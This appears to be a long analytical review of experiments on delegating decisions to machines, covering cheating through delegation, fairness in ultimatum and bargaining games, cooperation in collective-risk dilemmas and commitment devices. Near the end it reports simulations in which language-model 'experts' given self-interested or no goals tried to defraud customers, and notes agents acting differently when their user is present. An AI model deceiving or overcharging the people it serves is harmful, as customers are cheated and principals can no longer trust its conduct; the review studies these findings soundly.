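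### Small stakes and no obvious victim

Only about 25 cents was at stake in the die-roll task, which may be one reason 95% of people reported their own rolls honestly. With more money at stake, more of them might lie, which would shrink the gap between self-reporting and delegation. The gap could also grow, if people who would never type in a big lie would still turn a dial to get the same money. Studies 1 and 2 can't show which would happen, because the payments were the same in every version.

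An inflated die roll has no obvious victim, either. In the tax task, the victim is the Red Cross, and participants rated their support for it at 5.7 out of 7 on average. They still made about as many dishonest requests as in the die-roll task. But they had also worked for the money, and keeping earnings may feel more justified than claiming winnings. This could have offset any reluctance to take money from the Red Cross. Köbis and colleagues tested only ordinary-language requests in the tax task. The highest rates of cheating, which occurred with the example sets and the dial, therefore all come from a task without an obvious victim.

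Other research supports the die-roll task, finding that people who cheat on it are more likely to dodge fares, misbehave at school and deceive customers. But those people reported the rolls themselves, so the findings may not apply to people who set a dial. If about 85% of ordinary people choose a dishonest setting, choosing one can't be a sign of unusual dishonesty.

### Who chooses to delegate?

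In Study 2, 53% of participants delegated with rules, 51% with the example sets and 50% with the dial. The researchers had expected more delegation with the dial and the example sets than with rules. If people delegate in order to cheat comfortably, delegation should have been most common with the dial.

The people who delegated don't seem to have been unusually dishonest. In the rule-based version of Study 1, where everyone had to use the machine, about 25% asked it to cheat. In Study 2, people were free to decline the machine, and only 53% delegated. If everyone inclined to ask for cheating had delegated, they would have made up nearly half of that group, but the share was again about 25%. Apparently people did not choose the machine because they wanted to cheat, but many of them cheated once they were using it.

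Delegating around half the time is fairly typical, at least for short tasks in experiments. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, which didn't involve cheating, participants handed 41% of their decisions to a language model when the other party couldn't tell.

People were less keen on delegating after they had tried both delegating and doing the task themselves. At the end of Studies 3a and 4a, Köbis and colleagues asked participants how they would like to do similar tasks in future, and 74% in each study preferred to do them themselves. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who had cheated shared it. It may have little to do with ethics. Entering ten numbers takes hardly any more effort than writing instructions for someone else to enter them, so people might be much keener to use a machine that saved them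 hours of work.

The researchers also ran a supplementary study in which principals gave no instructions. Instead, they saw how various agents had reported die rolls and picked one to report for them, much as the principals in Hamman and colleagues' experiment could hire whichever agent gave away the least. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. It isn't clear why. Principals may feel worse about getting another person to lie for them, or they may trust a machine more to keep behaving as it had.

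## Do people instruct machines to be fairer than they are in person?

Although letting a machine report die rolls made people less honest, using a machine mostly seems to make people behave better in games where they split money or contribute to a shared good. The main evidence comes from nine experiments by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, four published in 2018 and five in 2019.

De Melo and colleagues had two opposite predictions for the 2018 experiments. People might be less fair when they act through an agent, because it puts distance between them and the other person. Earlier studies had found that people offer less to strangers than to friends, and less when nobody can identify them. But people might also be fairer, because programming an agent means deciding what it should do in situations that haven't come up yet, and they may fall back on norms such as fairness to keep those decisions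 consistent. If the gardener has a program sell her old mower, she should tell it to bargain harder than she would in person if distance matters most, but more fairly if deciding in advance matters most.

### Offering tickets and refusing them

In the first experiment, 197 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, acted as proposers. Each played one ultimatum game and one impunity game, with 20 lottery tickets to split in each. Some made their offers during the game, while others set an offer beforehand for an agent to make.

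Participants offered 7.22 tickets on average through an agent and 6.39 directly. An even split would be 10, so using an agent closed nearly a quarter of the gap. The effect is small and rather uncertain. If agents made no difference, chance alone would produce a difference this big about once in 23 tries, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.6 tickets. People also offered about one ticket less when the responder used an agent, a slightly larger effect in the opposite direction.

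*Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016), an earlier conference paper, very probably describes the same experiment with three fewer participants, rather than an independent confirmation, because the design and numbers match so closely. Its 194 participants offered an average of 7.09 tickets through an agent and 6.33 directly. Before the games, they took a standard test of how much they care about other people's payoffs. Those classed as cooperators offered an average of 8.01 tickets and the rest 5.41, a difference about three times as large as the one between using an agent and offering directly. There was no clear sign that using an agent affected one type more than the other, although a sample of this size could easily miss such a difference.

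Fear of refusal could also explain the higher offers. The responders were a computer script that accepted every offer of 10 or more, three quarters of offers of 8 or 9, a quarter of offers from 4 to 7, and nothing lower. A selfish proposer in the ultimatum game should therefore have offered 10, which guaranteed them 10 tickets. An offer of 8 would have left them 9 on average, and an offer of 4 only 4. Participants didn't know any of this, but anyone who considered the risk of refusal had a selfish reason to offer more.

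Average offers fell from 8.27 tickets in the ultimatum game to 5.34 in the impunity game, where the proposer loses nothing if the offer is refused. Fear of refusal therefore explains much of the generosity in the ultimatum game. It doesn't seem to explain the effect of using an agent, because the 2016 analysis showed no sign that this effect differed between the two games. This evidence is fairly weak, again because the sample was small.

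The second experiment had 198 participants act as responders to a scripted proposer who always offered 2 or 3 tickets. Those with an agent told it in advance whether to accept each possible offer, and the others answered when the offer arrived. Participants accepted 39% of the low offers through agents and 62% directly, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A third experiment, with 300 people, added the strategy-method group, who filled in the same kind of list without an agent. A fourth experiment used bargaining over several rounds.

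| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Direct | Through an agent | In advance, no agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (197 people) | Average offer out of 20 tickets | 6.39 | 7.22 | – |
| 2 (198 people) | Low offers accepted | 62% | 39% | – |
| 3 (300 people) | Low offers accepted | 60% | 45% | 46% |
| 4 (96 people) | Negotiations that reached a deal | 44% | 23% | – |

In the third of the four experiments, programming an agent lowered acceptance by 15 percentage points, and filling in a list with no agent lowered it by 14. Having a machine act for them apparently did not change responders' behavior any further, though the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about ten points. De Melo and colleagues accept this interpretation and suggest that deciding ahead of time causes the drop.

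They explain it by saying that programming makes people think through every case and look for rules that hold across all of them. This fits the responders, who had to answer for 21 possible offers. It fits the proposers less well, because they only had to choose one number, as they would have in person. Perhaps deciding early makes people fairer even with only one case to consider, but something else may also have raised the offers. The experiments can't settle this because no proposers fixed an offer in advance without an agent.

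The list itself might also matter, because seeing an offer of 2 next to an offer of 10 could make the 2 look worse, regardless of when the person decides. A responder who answers in person sees only one offer. A researcher could test this by showing the whole list to people who then answer in the moment.

### Did the people who used agents feel more distant?

In the second experiment, participants also answered eight questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how distant the other player seemed. The average distance was 3.20 among people who programmed agents and 2.70 among people who played directly. De Melo and colleagues conclude that programming an agent makes the other player feel more distant but also makes people fairer, so distance alone can't explain how people behave through agents.

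However, it is unclear whether a higher score on the scale means that people felt more distant or closer. Seven of the eight questions are about closeness, such as how likely the other player would be to become a close friend, or how welcome they would be as a neighbour. A higher score therefore means that people felt closer, unless the researchers reversed those answers before averaging them, which the paper doesn't mention. If they reversed them, the averages imply that participants felt quite close to an anonymous stranger who offered them 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. If they didn't, participants felt fairly distant from the stranger, which is easier to believe, but then the people who used agents felt closer to the other player, not more distant.

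So the questionnaire is poor evidence against the distance theory. A better reason to doubt the theory is that people made higher offers through agents, when it predicted lower ones.

The researchers have also changed their minds about the cause. In 2016 they suggested that people program an agent with their reputation in mind because they see it as a lasting representation of their values that will meet many others. In the 2018 paper they reject this explanation, because participants were anonymous and met each counterpart only once. Anonymity does make reputation an unlikely motive, but people may also care how they look to themselves, as Larson and Capra's double-blind experiment suggests. Someone who writes down a rule for sharing money may find it harder to ignore what the rule shows about them, though the experiments didn't test this.

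### Is it fair to refuse a low offer?

A proposer who offers more is fairer in the everyday sense, though it's less obvious that a responder who refuses more often is. Behavioural economists count refusing a low offer as fair, but a hard bargainer would also refuse one if a reputation for refusing brought better offers later. Participants here faced each proposer only once, so they had little to gain from bargaining hard.

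The impunity game separates the two motives more clearly, because turning down 3 tickets can't hurt the proposer and only makes the result less equal. About a third of responders refused anyway, and de Melo and colleagues found that responders refused more often through agents here too. It seems that many people wanted to protest, and were more willing to do so when they had to state a policy than when real tickets were in front of them. Protesting this way follows a norm but doesn't help anyone else.

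The other party doesn't necessarily gain when everyone uses agents. Offers might rise by a ticket or so, but more of the low ones would be refused.

### Bargaining with a tough buyer

The fourth experiment comes closest to the case of the gardener and her mower. Participants sold a batch of mobile phones and negotiated the price, the length of the warranty and the length of the buyer's financing contract. Each term earned them points, which became tickets for a $30 lottery. The best possible deal was worth 760 points, and they earned nothing if they failed to reach a deal. The buyer was a script that opened with an offer worth 30 points to the seller and raised it to only 140 by the sixth and last round.

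Some participants bargained for themselves, and others taught an agent to do it by telling it how to respond to 21 sample offers. The researchers told them that the agent would work out the rest through machine learning. People with agents conceded much less, lowering their demands by an average of 80 points over the negotiation, compared with 266 for people who bargained for themselves. Their last demand averaged 484 points, compared with 307. Of the people with agents, 77% reached no deal and left with nothing, compared with 56% of those who bargained for themselves.

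De Melo and colleagues treat this as more evidence that people are fairer when they act through agents, because the buyer was being unfair. But the sellers didn't know what any deal was worth to the buyer. They could tell that 140 points out of 760 was a bad deal for them, but not whether a deal worth 307 or 484 would have been even, so a demand of 484 might have been reasonable or greedy.

The sample offers may also have made people tougher. The sellers who bargained directly saw only the script's very low offers. Those who taught an agent also had to respond to samples from more generous buyers, including one who was offering 405 points by the sixth round and 470 after that. They may reasonably have expected the buyer to raise its offers, and held out. Their average final demand of 484 is close to the best sample offer, though this could be a coincidence. The two groups in the fourth experiment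 therefore differed in the offers they had seen, as well as in whether they used an agent.

Of the four experiments, the one with proposers is the most direct test of generosity, and it has the weakest result. The bigger effects come from people who refused or held out.

### Cooperation in self-driving cars

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, a 2019 paper by the same three researchers, used a different kind of game. Participants travelling in a simulated car chose between their own comfort and the environment by turning on the air conditioning or leaving it off.

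This is a social dilemma, in which each person does better by being selfish but everyone does worse if they all are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that turning on an air conditioner gives the user 4 points, but the pollution takes 2 points from each of four people, including the user. Anyone who turns one on gains 2 points overall, whatever the others do. If all four turn one on, each gains 4 points and loses 8, ending up 4 points worse off than if nobody had.

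In the first of the five experiments, 96 Americans played in groups of four, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* At each of ten stops, the four players chose whether to turn on the car's air conditioning, simultaneously and without communicating. Half decided in the moment and half programmed the decision in advance. Those who programmed the car were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, regardless of how selfish or selfless they had rated themselves.

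*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, reports that the researchers had expected people to become more selfish. Its five experiments had 1,225 participants in total, considerably more than the 2018 experiments, and the dilemma also avoids the ambiguity about refusals. Leaving the air conditioning off is a personal sacrifice that benefits the others, so it is hard to mistake for tough bargaining.

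In the second experiment, the researchers used a mediation test to check whether programming led to more cooperation by changing people's state of mind. They found that programming made the selfish short-term reward less salient, meaning that it stood out less in people's minds, and that lower salience was associated with more cooperation. Random assignment supports the claim that programming changed what people paid attention to, but not that this change made them cooperate, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how salient the reward was. People who had already chosen to cooperate may have thought less about what they were giving up.

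Pacific Standard illustrates the idea with someone at a stoplight who feels hot and switches on the air conditioning by reflex. But the experiment's simulated car couldn't make participants hot, so the comfort they gave up was only a payoff in the game. If planning ahead also weakens the temptation to relieve real heat, the effect could be larger on actual roads than in the experiment. It's equally possible that people who set a car's controls once and then felt hot on every journey would soon change the setting.

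Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that in the third experiment, programming still increased cooperation when participants could change their original choices, so people didn't cooperate more merely because the program locked them in. Some may have left the program alone because changing it was a nuisance, but that would also happen with a real car.

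In another experiment, programming had its effect whether the other players were cooperative or competitive. Personal experience also influenced how people programmed their machines. The two findings are compatible, because bad experiences could make everyone less cooperative while leaving a gap between people who program and people who drive. The effect also appeared in the last experiment, where the task had nothing to do with vehicles. This is a useful check, because people choosing between comfort and the environment can more or less tell which answer is the decent one.

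Other researchers have found some support for this. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* found that participants cooperated more when they programmed an autonomous vehicle in advance than when they interacted directly. In the collective-risk dilemma, Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that 87.5% of groups reached the target when members customised agents, compared with 66.67% when people played for themselves.

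Shirado and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion about cars in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023). They had 300 online participants drive small robotic cars by remote control in situations where the drivers had to coordinate. Automatic braking made people more altruistic, but automatic steering stopped them from developing reciprocity, the habit of returning one another's favours. These drivers didn't give their cars instructions about how to treat people, which probably explains much of the difference from the air-conditioning experiments. Someone who sets a car's policy in advance has to think about what the others will get, which a driver never has to do when the car steers around every problem.

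### When people build agents that ask for more

The oldest evidence on this question comes from computer scientists who wanted to save money on experiments. A company could, for example, test a pricing scheme on agents programmed by ordinary users, known as peer-designed agents, instead of recruiting people. These agents are useful only if they act as the users themselves would, so several teams checked whether people program them that way.

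De Melo and colleagues describe mixed results. Studies of economic exchanges and of parking found no difference between people's own decisions and those of their agents. Grosz, Kraus and Talman (2004) had people negotiate in Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade the coloured chips they need to move. People were more demanding through an agent than in person. Elmalech, Sarne and Agmon found that people who programmed an agent made decisions closer to those of the rational players in game theory. In a game about trust and revenge, Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld found no change in trust but slightly more revenge.

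The finding by Elmalech and colleagues is the hardest to reconcile with the 2018 experiments. In game theory, a purely self-interested responder in the ultimatum game accepts any offer above zero, since a few tickets are better than none. If programming an agent makes people more like this, they should accept more low offers through agents, but de Melo and colleagues' participants accepted fewer. The difference may be due to the tasks. Someone building an agent to do well in a complicated game could treat it as a puzzle to solve, whereas someone given a list of offers to accept or refuse has little to work out except which offers they find acceptable.

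The finding by Grosz and colleagues doesn't clearly support either side. De Melo and colleagues first cite it as a sign that people program agents to be less fair. Before their own bargaining experiment, they cite it again as a reason to expect tougher demands through agents, which they then count as fairness. They could argue that the phone buyer was unfair and deserved resistance. But higher demands made through an agent don't by themselves show that people have become more or less fair, because that depends on whether the other side was offering a reasonable deal.

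De Melo and colleagues also point out that Azaria and colleagues had agents play only against agents and people only against people. The extra revenge could therefore be due to the type of opponent rather than the programming.

### Telling a language model how to bargain

All these agents did roughly what people had set them to do. Companies now use agents with much more freedom. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* mentions that agents from the company Pactum negotiate with Walmart's suppliers and close deals in days instead of weeks or months. Someone who gives a language model a few sentences of instructions may not have thought about every offer it might receive, so de Melo and colleagues' explanation for greater fairness may no longer apply.

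Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people instruct language models to negotiate for them. According to Erlei and Meub's (2026) summary in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, the agents often agreed on fair splits, much as people do, but the outcomes varied more. People's personalities also affected how their agents behaved, through the instructions they wrote. This suggests that norms of fairness can survive delegation to a language model, but it doesn't show that delegating makes people fairer. Because the outcomes varied more, a reasonable average can hide more very good and very bad deals.

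It is also harder to tell whose fairness such an experiment measures. If two language models split the money evenly, the people they represent may have asked for that, or the models may tend to do it anyway. The user's presence can matter too, and *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) examines how it changes an agent's behaviour in a negotiation. De Melo and colleagues avoided this problem in the ticket games by having participants specify every decision.

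Erlei and Meub's own simulations show that an AI agent's honesty can depend heavily on the goal it is given. GPT-5.1 played both customers and experts in markets like car repair, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. An expert could leave a serious problem unsolved, sell an expensive treatment for a small problem, or charge for work it hadn't done. Experts given no goal or told to be self-interested tried to defraud customers when they could. When experts were told to care about inequality or about everyone's total gains, dishonesty almost disappeared in single encounters. Over repeated rounds, experts told to care about inequality rarely left a problem unsolved but more often sold unnecessary treatment.

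No human principals took part in these simulations, so they don't show what people would ask for. But they do suggest that someone who would have been honest in person could end up with a dishonest agent by not mentioning honesty. The responders in the ticket games couldn't leave anything out in this way, because the form required an answer for every offer.

Fair-minded people may have a financial reason to show others the goal they give a machine. Erlei (2025), also summarized by Erlei and Meub, found that human experts who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by handing their decisions to a language model with a goal that customers could see. When the goal was hidden, customers trusted the model less than they trusted a human expert.

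## Does it help to fix the decision in advance?

In a study by de Melo and colleagues, responders refused about as many low offers when they filled in a list beforehand as when they programmed an agent. This suggests that the timing of a decision matters more than the use of a machine. If so, deciding early should change people's behaviour even without a machine. Economists and psychologists have tested this prediction many times.

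### Two ways an early decision could help

Suppose the gardener decides in January to declare all the cash she earns this year. The honest choice is easy then because the tax isn't due until the following April, and it gets harder when she has to pay. Deciding in January may help simply because she is further from the temptation.

An early decision can also bind her. If she sets her bookkeeping software in January to log every cash payment, and it never lets her delete an entry, she can't drop the $3,000 in April even if she wants to. Researchers call this a commitment device. The classic example is Ulysses, who told his crew to tie him to his ship so that he could hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008), which cites this example, reviews research on conflicts between what people want to do and what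 they think they should do. It also describes a Philippine bank that offered some clients a savings account they couldn't touch until they reached a date or target they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, yet 28% chose it, and clients who got the offer saved 81% more over the year than clients who didn't.

In a group, a binding decision can also keep people from acting on anger or fear. Someone who means to pay into a common pot may stop when she sees another member pay nothing, but an agent with fixed instructions will keep paying.

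Deciding in advance may help little unless the decision is binding. Milkman and colleagues describe a model by the economist David Laibson in which people give immediate gains and losses full weight but multiply all future ones by a fraction, β. (The model also includes ordinary discounting, which makes no difference here.) Suppose β is one half, and declaring the cash in April lowers the gardener's satisfaction by 4 units that day but raises it by 6 later through peace of mind. In January both the loss and the gain are in the future, so she values declaring at ½ × (−4 + 6) = 1 and resolves to do it. In April the loss is immediate, so the value falls to −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, and she will change her mind unless something stops her.

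An experiment could separate the effect of deciding early from the effect of being bound by the decision by comparing three groups: people who decide in the moment, people who decide early but can freely change their minds later, and people who decide early and can't. Binding adds nothing if both early groups behave alike, but it explains the effect if those who can change their minds end up acting like people who decide in the moment. None of the experiments with agents described below has all three groups. De Melo and colleagues' car experiments are evidence that binding isn't the whole explanation, since programming the car helped even when people could revise the program.

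### Answering in advance without a machine

Most of the evidence on deciding in advance comes from economists testing whether the strategy method distorts their results. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) collected 29 comparisons between answers people gave in advance and answers they gave in the moment. It classed 16 as showing no difference, nine as mixed and four as showing a difference.

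Even the comparisons that do show a difference don't suggest that people are kinder when they decide in advance. In a trust game by Casari and Cason, the first player could give up 10 units so that the second received 50, and the second player could then send some back. Second players who had seen the transfer returned 12.6 units on average, while those who answered in advance promised 7.4.

People seem to be less vengeful when they decide in advance. Brosig and colleagues let players punish a selfish move at a small cost to themselves, and 42% did so after seeing the move, but nobody did when deciding beforehand. In an earlier experiment by Brandts and Charness, players chose to punish a partner for lying and then acting selfishly 56% of the time in the moment and 28% in advance. Brandts and Charness count five studies on punishing others or refusing their offers, and in all five people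 did this less when they decided in advance. If deciding in advance made no difference, the chance of all five studies finding this would be one in 32.

De Melo and colleagues' responders, by contrast, refused more often when they decided in advance. It isn't obvious why. The survey offers little evidence that thinking through many cases makes people fairer, since none of the 16 comparisons with three or more cases showed a clear difference, and all four clear differences came from experiments in which people answered for at most two.

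Chen and Schonger offer a possible explanation in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*. The two methods are equivalent in monetary terms but not necessarily in what participants care about, because an answer for one case can affect how someone feels in another. A responder who writes that she would refuse an insulting offer may enjoy having written it even if the offer never comes, which makes it easier to stand on principle on a form than in person. This would fit de Melo and colleagues' result, but it makes the five studies on punishment harder to explain.

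Many of the comparisons in the survey also include too few people to distinguish a real difference from chance. In one trust game with 19 responders in each version, eight cooperated when they decided in the moment and five when they decided in advance. That gap of 16 percentage points could be real or due to chance.

In a far larger experiment, *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), over 8,000 online participants played a small ultimatum game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. Answering in advance did not appear to change how readily people rewarded cooperation or refused unfair offers. It did make them less likely to reward a selfish move or refuse a fair offer, which the paper interprets as fewer mistakes. Both games offered only two options, and the survey suggests that a difference is most likely to appear in games with few cases. So this is quite strong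 evidence that, at least in simple games, deciding early doesn't make people fairer.

Binding people to their advance answers can't have much effect on those who would have stuck to them anyway, and few people changed their answers when researchers let them. In a trust game by Fong and colleagues, 12 of 80 responders paid a small fee to change their answer, half of them to give more and half to give less. In an experiment on insurance, two of 63 people changed theirs.

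When people changed their plans more often, holding them to those plans would have made them harsher. Offerman and colleagues recommended that some participants respond to selfishness by withdrawing cooperation. Eight of 30 choices then departed from the strategy the player had submitted, typically because a player who had adopted the recommended strategy cooperated anyway.

The form of the instructions can matter as well as their timing. In *Norm shifts under the strategy method* (Columbus and Böhm, 2021), 1,088 people in Germany decided how much of €10 to send to another participant, who would receive double. They first chose a single amount without knowing what the other person would do, then filled in a table with a reply to every amount the other person might send, from €0 to €10. The single choice averaged €5.94, but the table replies to the amounts people had expected from the other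 person averaged €4.72.

Timing can't explain this gap, because people made both decisions before learning anything about the other player. In a second study, Columbus and Böhm found that people considered it most appropriate to give half when making a single choice, but to match the other person when filling in the table. Someone who expects a partner to give little therefore has a socially acceptable reason to give little in the table. The gap may also partly reflect second thoughts, because everyone made the single choice first. Still, an interface that has people decide in advance what to do if others give little may encourage them to give little in return.

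### Choices that take effect later

In the experiments so far, people who answered in advance did so only shortly before the outcome. A longer delay has clearer effects. *Future lock-in* (Rogers and Bazerman, 2008) reports four experiments on choices that people think they should make but don't want to. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Beware Commitment*, half of the participants in one experiment were told that a policy would start in the distant future, for example in two years, and the other half were told that it would start as soon as possible. Support was stronger when the policy would start later. The policies included a higher petrol price to cut pollution and a limit on fishing that would make seafood more expensive.

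This seems to be partly because people think about distant events more abstractly. Milkman and colleagues explain that people think of cleaner air when a petrol tax is two years away, but of the price at the pump when it starts now.

People can say they support a policy without spending anything, so evidence with real money is more convincing. Milkman and colleagues describe a study by Anna Breman of people who gave monthly to a large charity and had agreed to give more. Those asked to start in two months raised their donation by 32% more than those asked to start in one. They also skipped one month of the increase, but their larger increase still brings the charity about 20% more extra income over the first year than the smaller one does. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Help People Do the Right Thing* reports that Rogers advises fundraisers to stress that a contribution will take effect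 in the future.

Deciding in advance probably doesn't explain why people behave better through agents in the laboratory, because they program the agent shortly before it acts and get paid at the end whether they use one or not. It could matter more for real agents, which may follow a standing instruction for months. Even then, a delay helps only people who already think they should do the right thing, and the participant who told an agent that taxes are theft would presumably have said the same months earlier.

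### A group game with a shared target

Fernández Domingos and colleagues argue that delegation works as a commitment device, and they tested this in a game where there is a real risk that players get discouraged halfway through. In their version of the collective-risk dilemma, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120, half of what the group started with, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses their remaining units.

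A player who has paid *c* units keeps 40 − *c* if the group succeeds. If it fails, the player can expect (1 − *p*)(40 − *c*) on average, where *p* is the risk of losing everything:

| The player pays | Group succeeds | Group fails, 90% risk | Group fails, 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, a fair share | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Nothing | 40 | 4 | 20 |

At 90% risk, each member of a group ends up with 20 units if everyone pays a fair share, and can expect 4 on average if nobody pays. The group therefore has good reason to reach the target, but each member would prefer the others to pay for it.

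Some participants played for themselves, while others picked one of five ready-made agents, known to them only by letters. Three of these agents always paid the same amount (0, 2 or 4). The fourth paid only if the other five players had together paid 10 or less in the previous round, and the fifth only if they had paid 10 or more. Other participants customised an agent by choosing its first payment, a threshold, and what it should pay when the others' payments were above, at or below that threshold. Nobody could change an agent during the game.

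Groups reached the target in 8 of 12 cases when people played for themselves, 13 of 15 with ready-made agents and 7 of 8 with customised ones. These differences could be due to chance, because the samples are small. About 210 people took part, but they formed only 35 groups, and each group counts as one observation. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a result at least this uneven if delegation makes no difference. That probability is about 0.36 for 8 of 12 against 13 of 15, and about 0.20 when both kinds of agent are combined (20 of 23). If two more of the groups without agents had succeeded, their success rate would have been 83%, close to the 87% for groups with agents.

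The comparison has other weaknesses. The data on groups without agents came from an earlier paper by the same researchers, so those participants may have differed from the rest in other ways. The baseline is also uncertain, because only 5 of 10 groups succeeded in an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues with the same risk.

There is some sign that people playing for themselves gave up partway through, which a commitment device should prevent. Between the fourth and sixth rounds, zero payments became more common in groups that went on to fail and slightly less common in groups that succeeded. Someone whose agent has fixed instructions can't give up midway out of disappointment with the others. But using agents changed two things at once, because people had to decide early and couldn't revise their decisions. Without a comparison group that planned ahead but could revise, the experiment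 can't show that binding people to their decisions made the difference.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues also formed mixed groups of three people and three agents copied from successful customised groups. Only 11 of the 16 mixed groups reached the target, about the same share as when everyone played without an agent. Adding players whose decisions were fixed in advance was apparently not enough to get the others to cooperate more.

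### When agents miss the target

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from a larger experiment, with 460 people in 115 groups of four. Each player started with 40 coins, and if a group missed its target of 80, there was a 50% risk of losing everything. Some players could pay 0, 2 or 4 coins a round, and others 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4.

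People who delegated filled in a table that set what their agent would pay in the first round and how it would respond to the others' average payment in the previous round. They could also set the agent to switch to a second set of responses once the common account reached an amount they chose.

With three payment options, groups with agents paid in more than groups without them, but were not clearly more successful. With five options, groups with agents didn't pay in significantly more, and only around half of them reached the target, compared with 20 of the 22 groups (91%) that played for themselves. Across both versions of the first game, 42 of 71 groups with agents succeeded (59%), compared with 37 of 44 groups without them (84%).

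Terrucha and colleagues blame poor precision. In the first game, groups with agents and three options paid in 91.78 coins on average. Coins above 80 have no effect, so some of these contributions were wasted. When the same groups played again, the average was 79.85, very close to the target. But an average near the target doesn't help much when totals vary widely, because groups that fall just short get nothing for their contributions. People playing for themselves can see the total and add a few coins in the last rounds, but the agents could do so only if someone had planned for it.

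Near misses are expensive in this game. At 50% risk, if everyone pays 20 coins and the group succeeds, each player ends up with 20. If nobody pays, the group fails, but each player has an even chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 20 on average. Paying and failing is the worst outcome, because a player who has paid 20 then keeps only 10 on average. If everyone pays about 20 and the chance of success is *q*, each player can expect 20*q* + 10(1 − *q*), or 10 + 10*q*. That is about 19 coins at a success rate of 91%, but only 15 at 50%. On these figures, the groups with agents and five options would have earned more, on average, by paying nothing.

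In both games, members of the same group also ended up with more unequal amounts when they used agents. Fernández Domingos and colleagues likewise found that payoffs varied more with agents. People who play in person can cut back when others pay too little, while an agent may keep paying more than its share for all ten rounds.

The second game came as a surprise, and people who had delegated could reprogram their agents for it, so it gives some idea of what happens after a commitment ends. After a failure, people with agents raised their contributions. Groups without agents that had failed the first game contributed less than those that had succeeded, and were less likely to reach the target. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate may see a low payment as a mistake rather than a betrayal, or may be calmer because they decide in advance. If so, the benefit doesn't depend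 on people being bound by their decisions, since everyone was free to give up between games.

I would be cautious about that conclusion, because only seven groups without agents failed the first game. People with agents also saw how the others had programmed theirs, and most agents were set to respond to what others paid. If they saw that a low payer's agent would have paid more in a different group, they had a reason to forgive that person. People playing without agents had no such information.

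The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why delegation looked better in the earlier one. The later one had smaller groups, a lower risk and a more complicated agent. The ready-made agents in the earlier one also stopped paying once the group reached its target, which prevented some of the waste.

### Is a flawed agent better than a fallible person?

In *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues used a mathematical model to ask whether it is better to make a mistake once, when setting up an agent, or to risk a new mistake in every round. The players are all simulated, and each follows one of five strategies: always pay 0, always pay 2, always pay 4, match what others pay, or make up for what others don't pay. They play in groups of six at 90% risk. Players copy one another, so strategies that earn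 more become more common in the population of 100.

Players without an agent may pay the wrong amount in any round. Players who program an agent may get any of its four settings wrong, and players who choose a ready-made agent may pick the wrong one. Once the game starts, the agents follow their instructions perfectly.

Mistakes of every kind made groups less successful, but rare mistakes did less damage when people delegated. Populations that programmed agents succeeded more often than those that played for themselves when the error probability was below about 16%, and populations that used ready-made agents did so when it was below about 45%. In the simulation, the strategy of paying nothing spread quickly when people made even rare mistakes during play, but more slowly when they made their mistakes beforehand.

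The comparison partly reflects how many chances each player has to make a mistake. At an error probability of 10%, someone who plays ten rounds has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Someone who programs four settings has a 34% chance, and someone who picks an agent has a 10% chance. Terrucha and colleagues acknowledge that they had no experimental evidence on how error rates differ, so they used the same probability throughout. People could easily make more mistakes with an unfamiliar table of settings than when deciding whether to pay 2 coins or 4.

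More importantly, the simulated players never correct a mistake. Real people who pay too little in one round can pay more in the next, and this seems to be how the groups without agents did so well in the 2025 experiment. The model therefore shows that committing to a slightly wrong plan can be better than playing erratically, but it is much weaker evidence about people who notice and fix their errors.

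The model also predicts that people will be more willing to use ready-made agents than ones they have to program, because choosing an agent leaves less room for error. Most participants in the study by Fernández Domingos and colleagues said they would rather play for themselves next time, but those who had customised an agent were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked one.

### Is paying in ethical, or just prudent?

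All this work treats paying into the account as prosocial, but a selfish person may have good reason to pay. Suppose the other five players in the 90% game have paid 100 units between them, and the last player must decide whether to supply the missing 20. If she pays, she keeps 20 units for certain, while if she refuses, she keeps an average of 4. She would be better off paying any amount less than 36 units to keep the rest of her money. Her payment also raises the amount each of the others can expect to keep from 2 units to 20, but she could have a selfish reason to pay even if she didn't care about them.

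At 50% risk, self-interest is a weaker reason to pay. If the other three players have paid 60 coins in total and the fourth supplies the last 20, she keeps 20 for certain. If she refuses, she can expect 20 on average. Paying costs her nothing on average and raises the others' expected payoffs by 10 coins each. Someone who dislikes risk would still pay for selfish reasons, but here concern for the others can decide whether a player pays.

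Her beliefs about the others also matter. If she thinks the group will reach the target without her, or miss it whatever she does, she will expect her payment to be wasted. Two equally generous people could therefore program very different agents because one trusts the group more.

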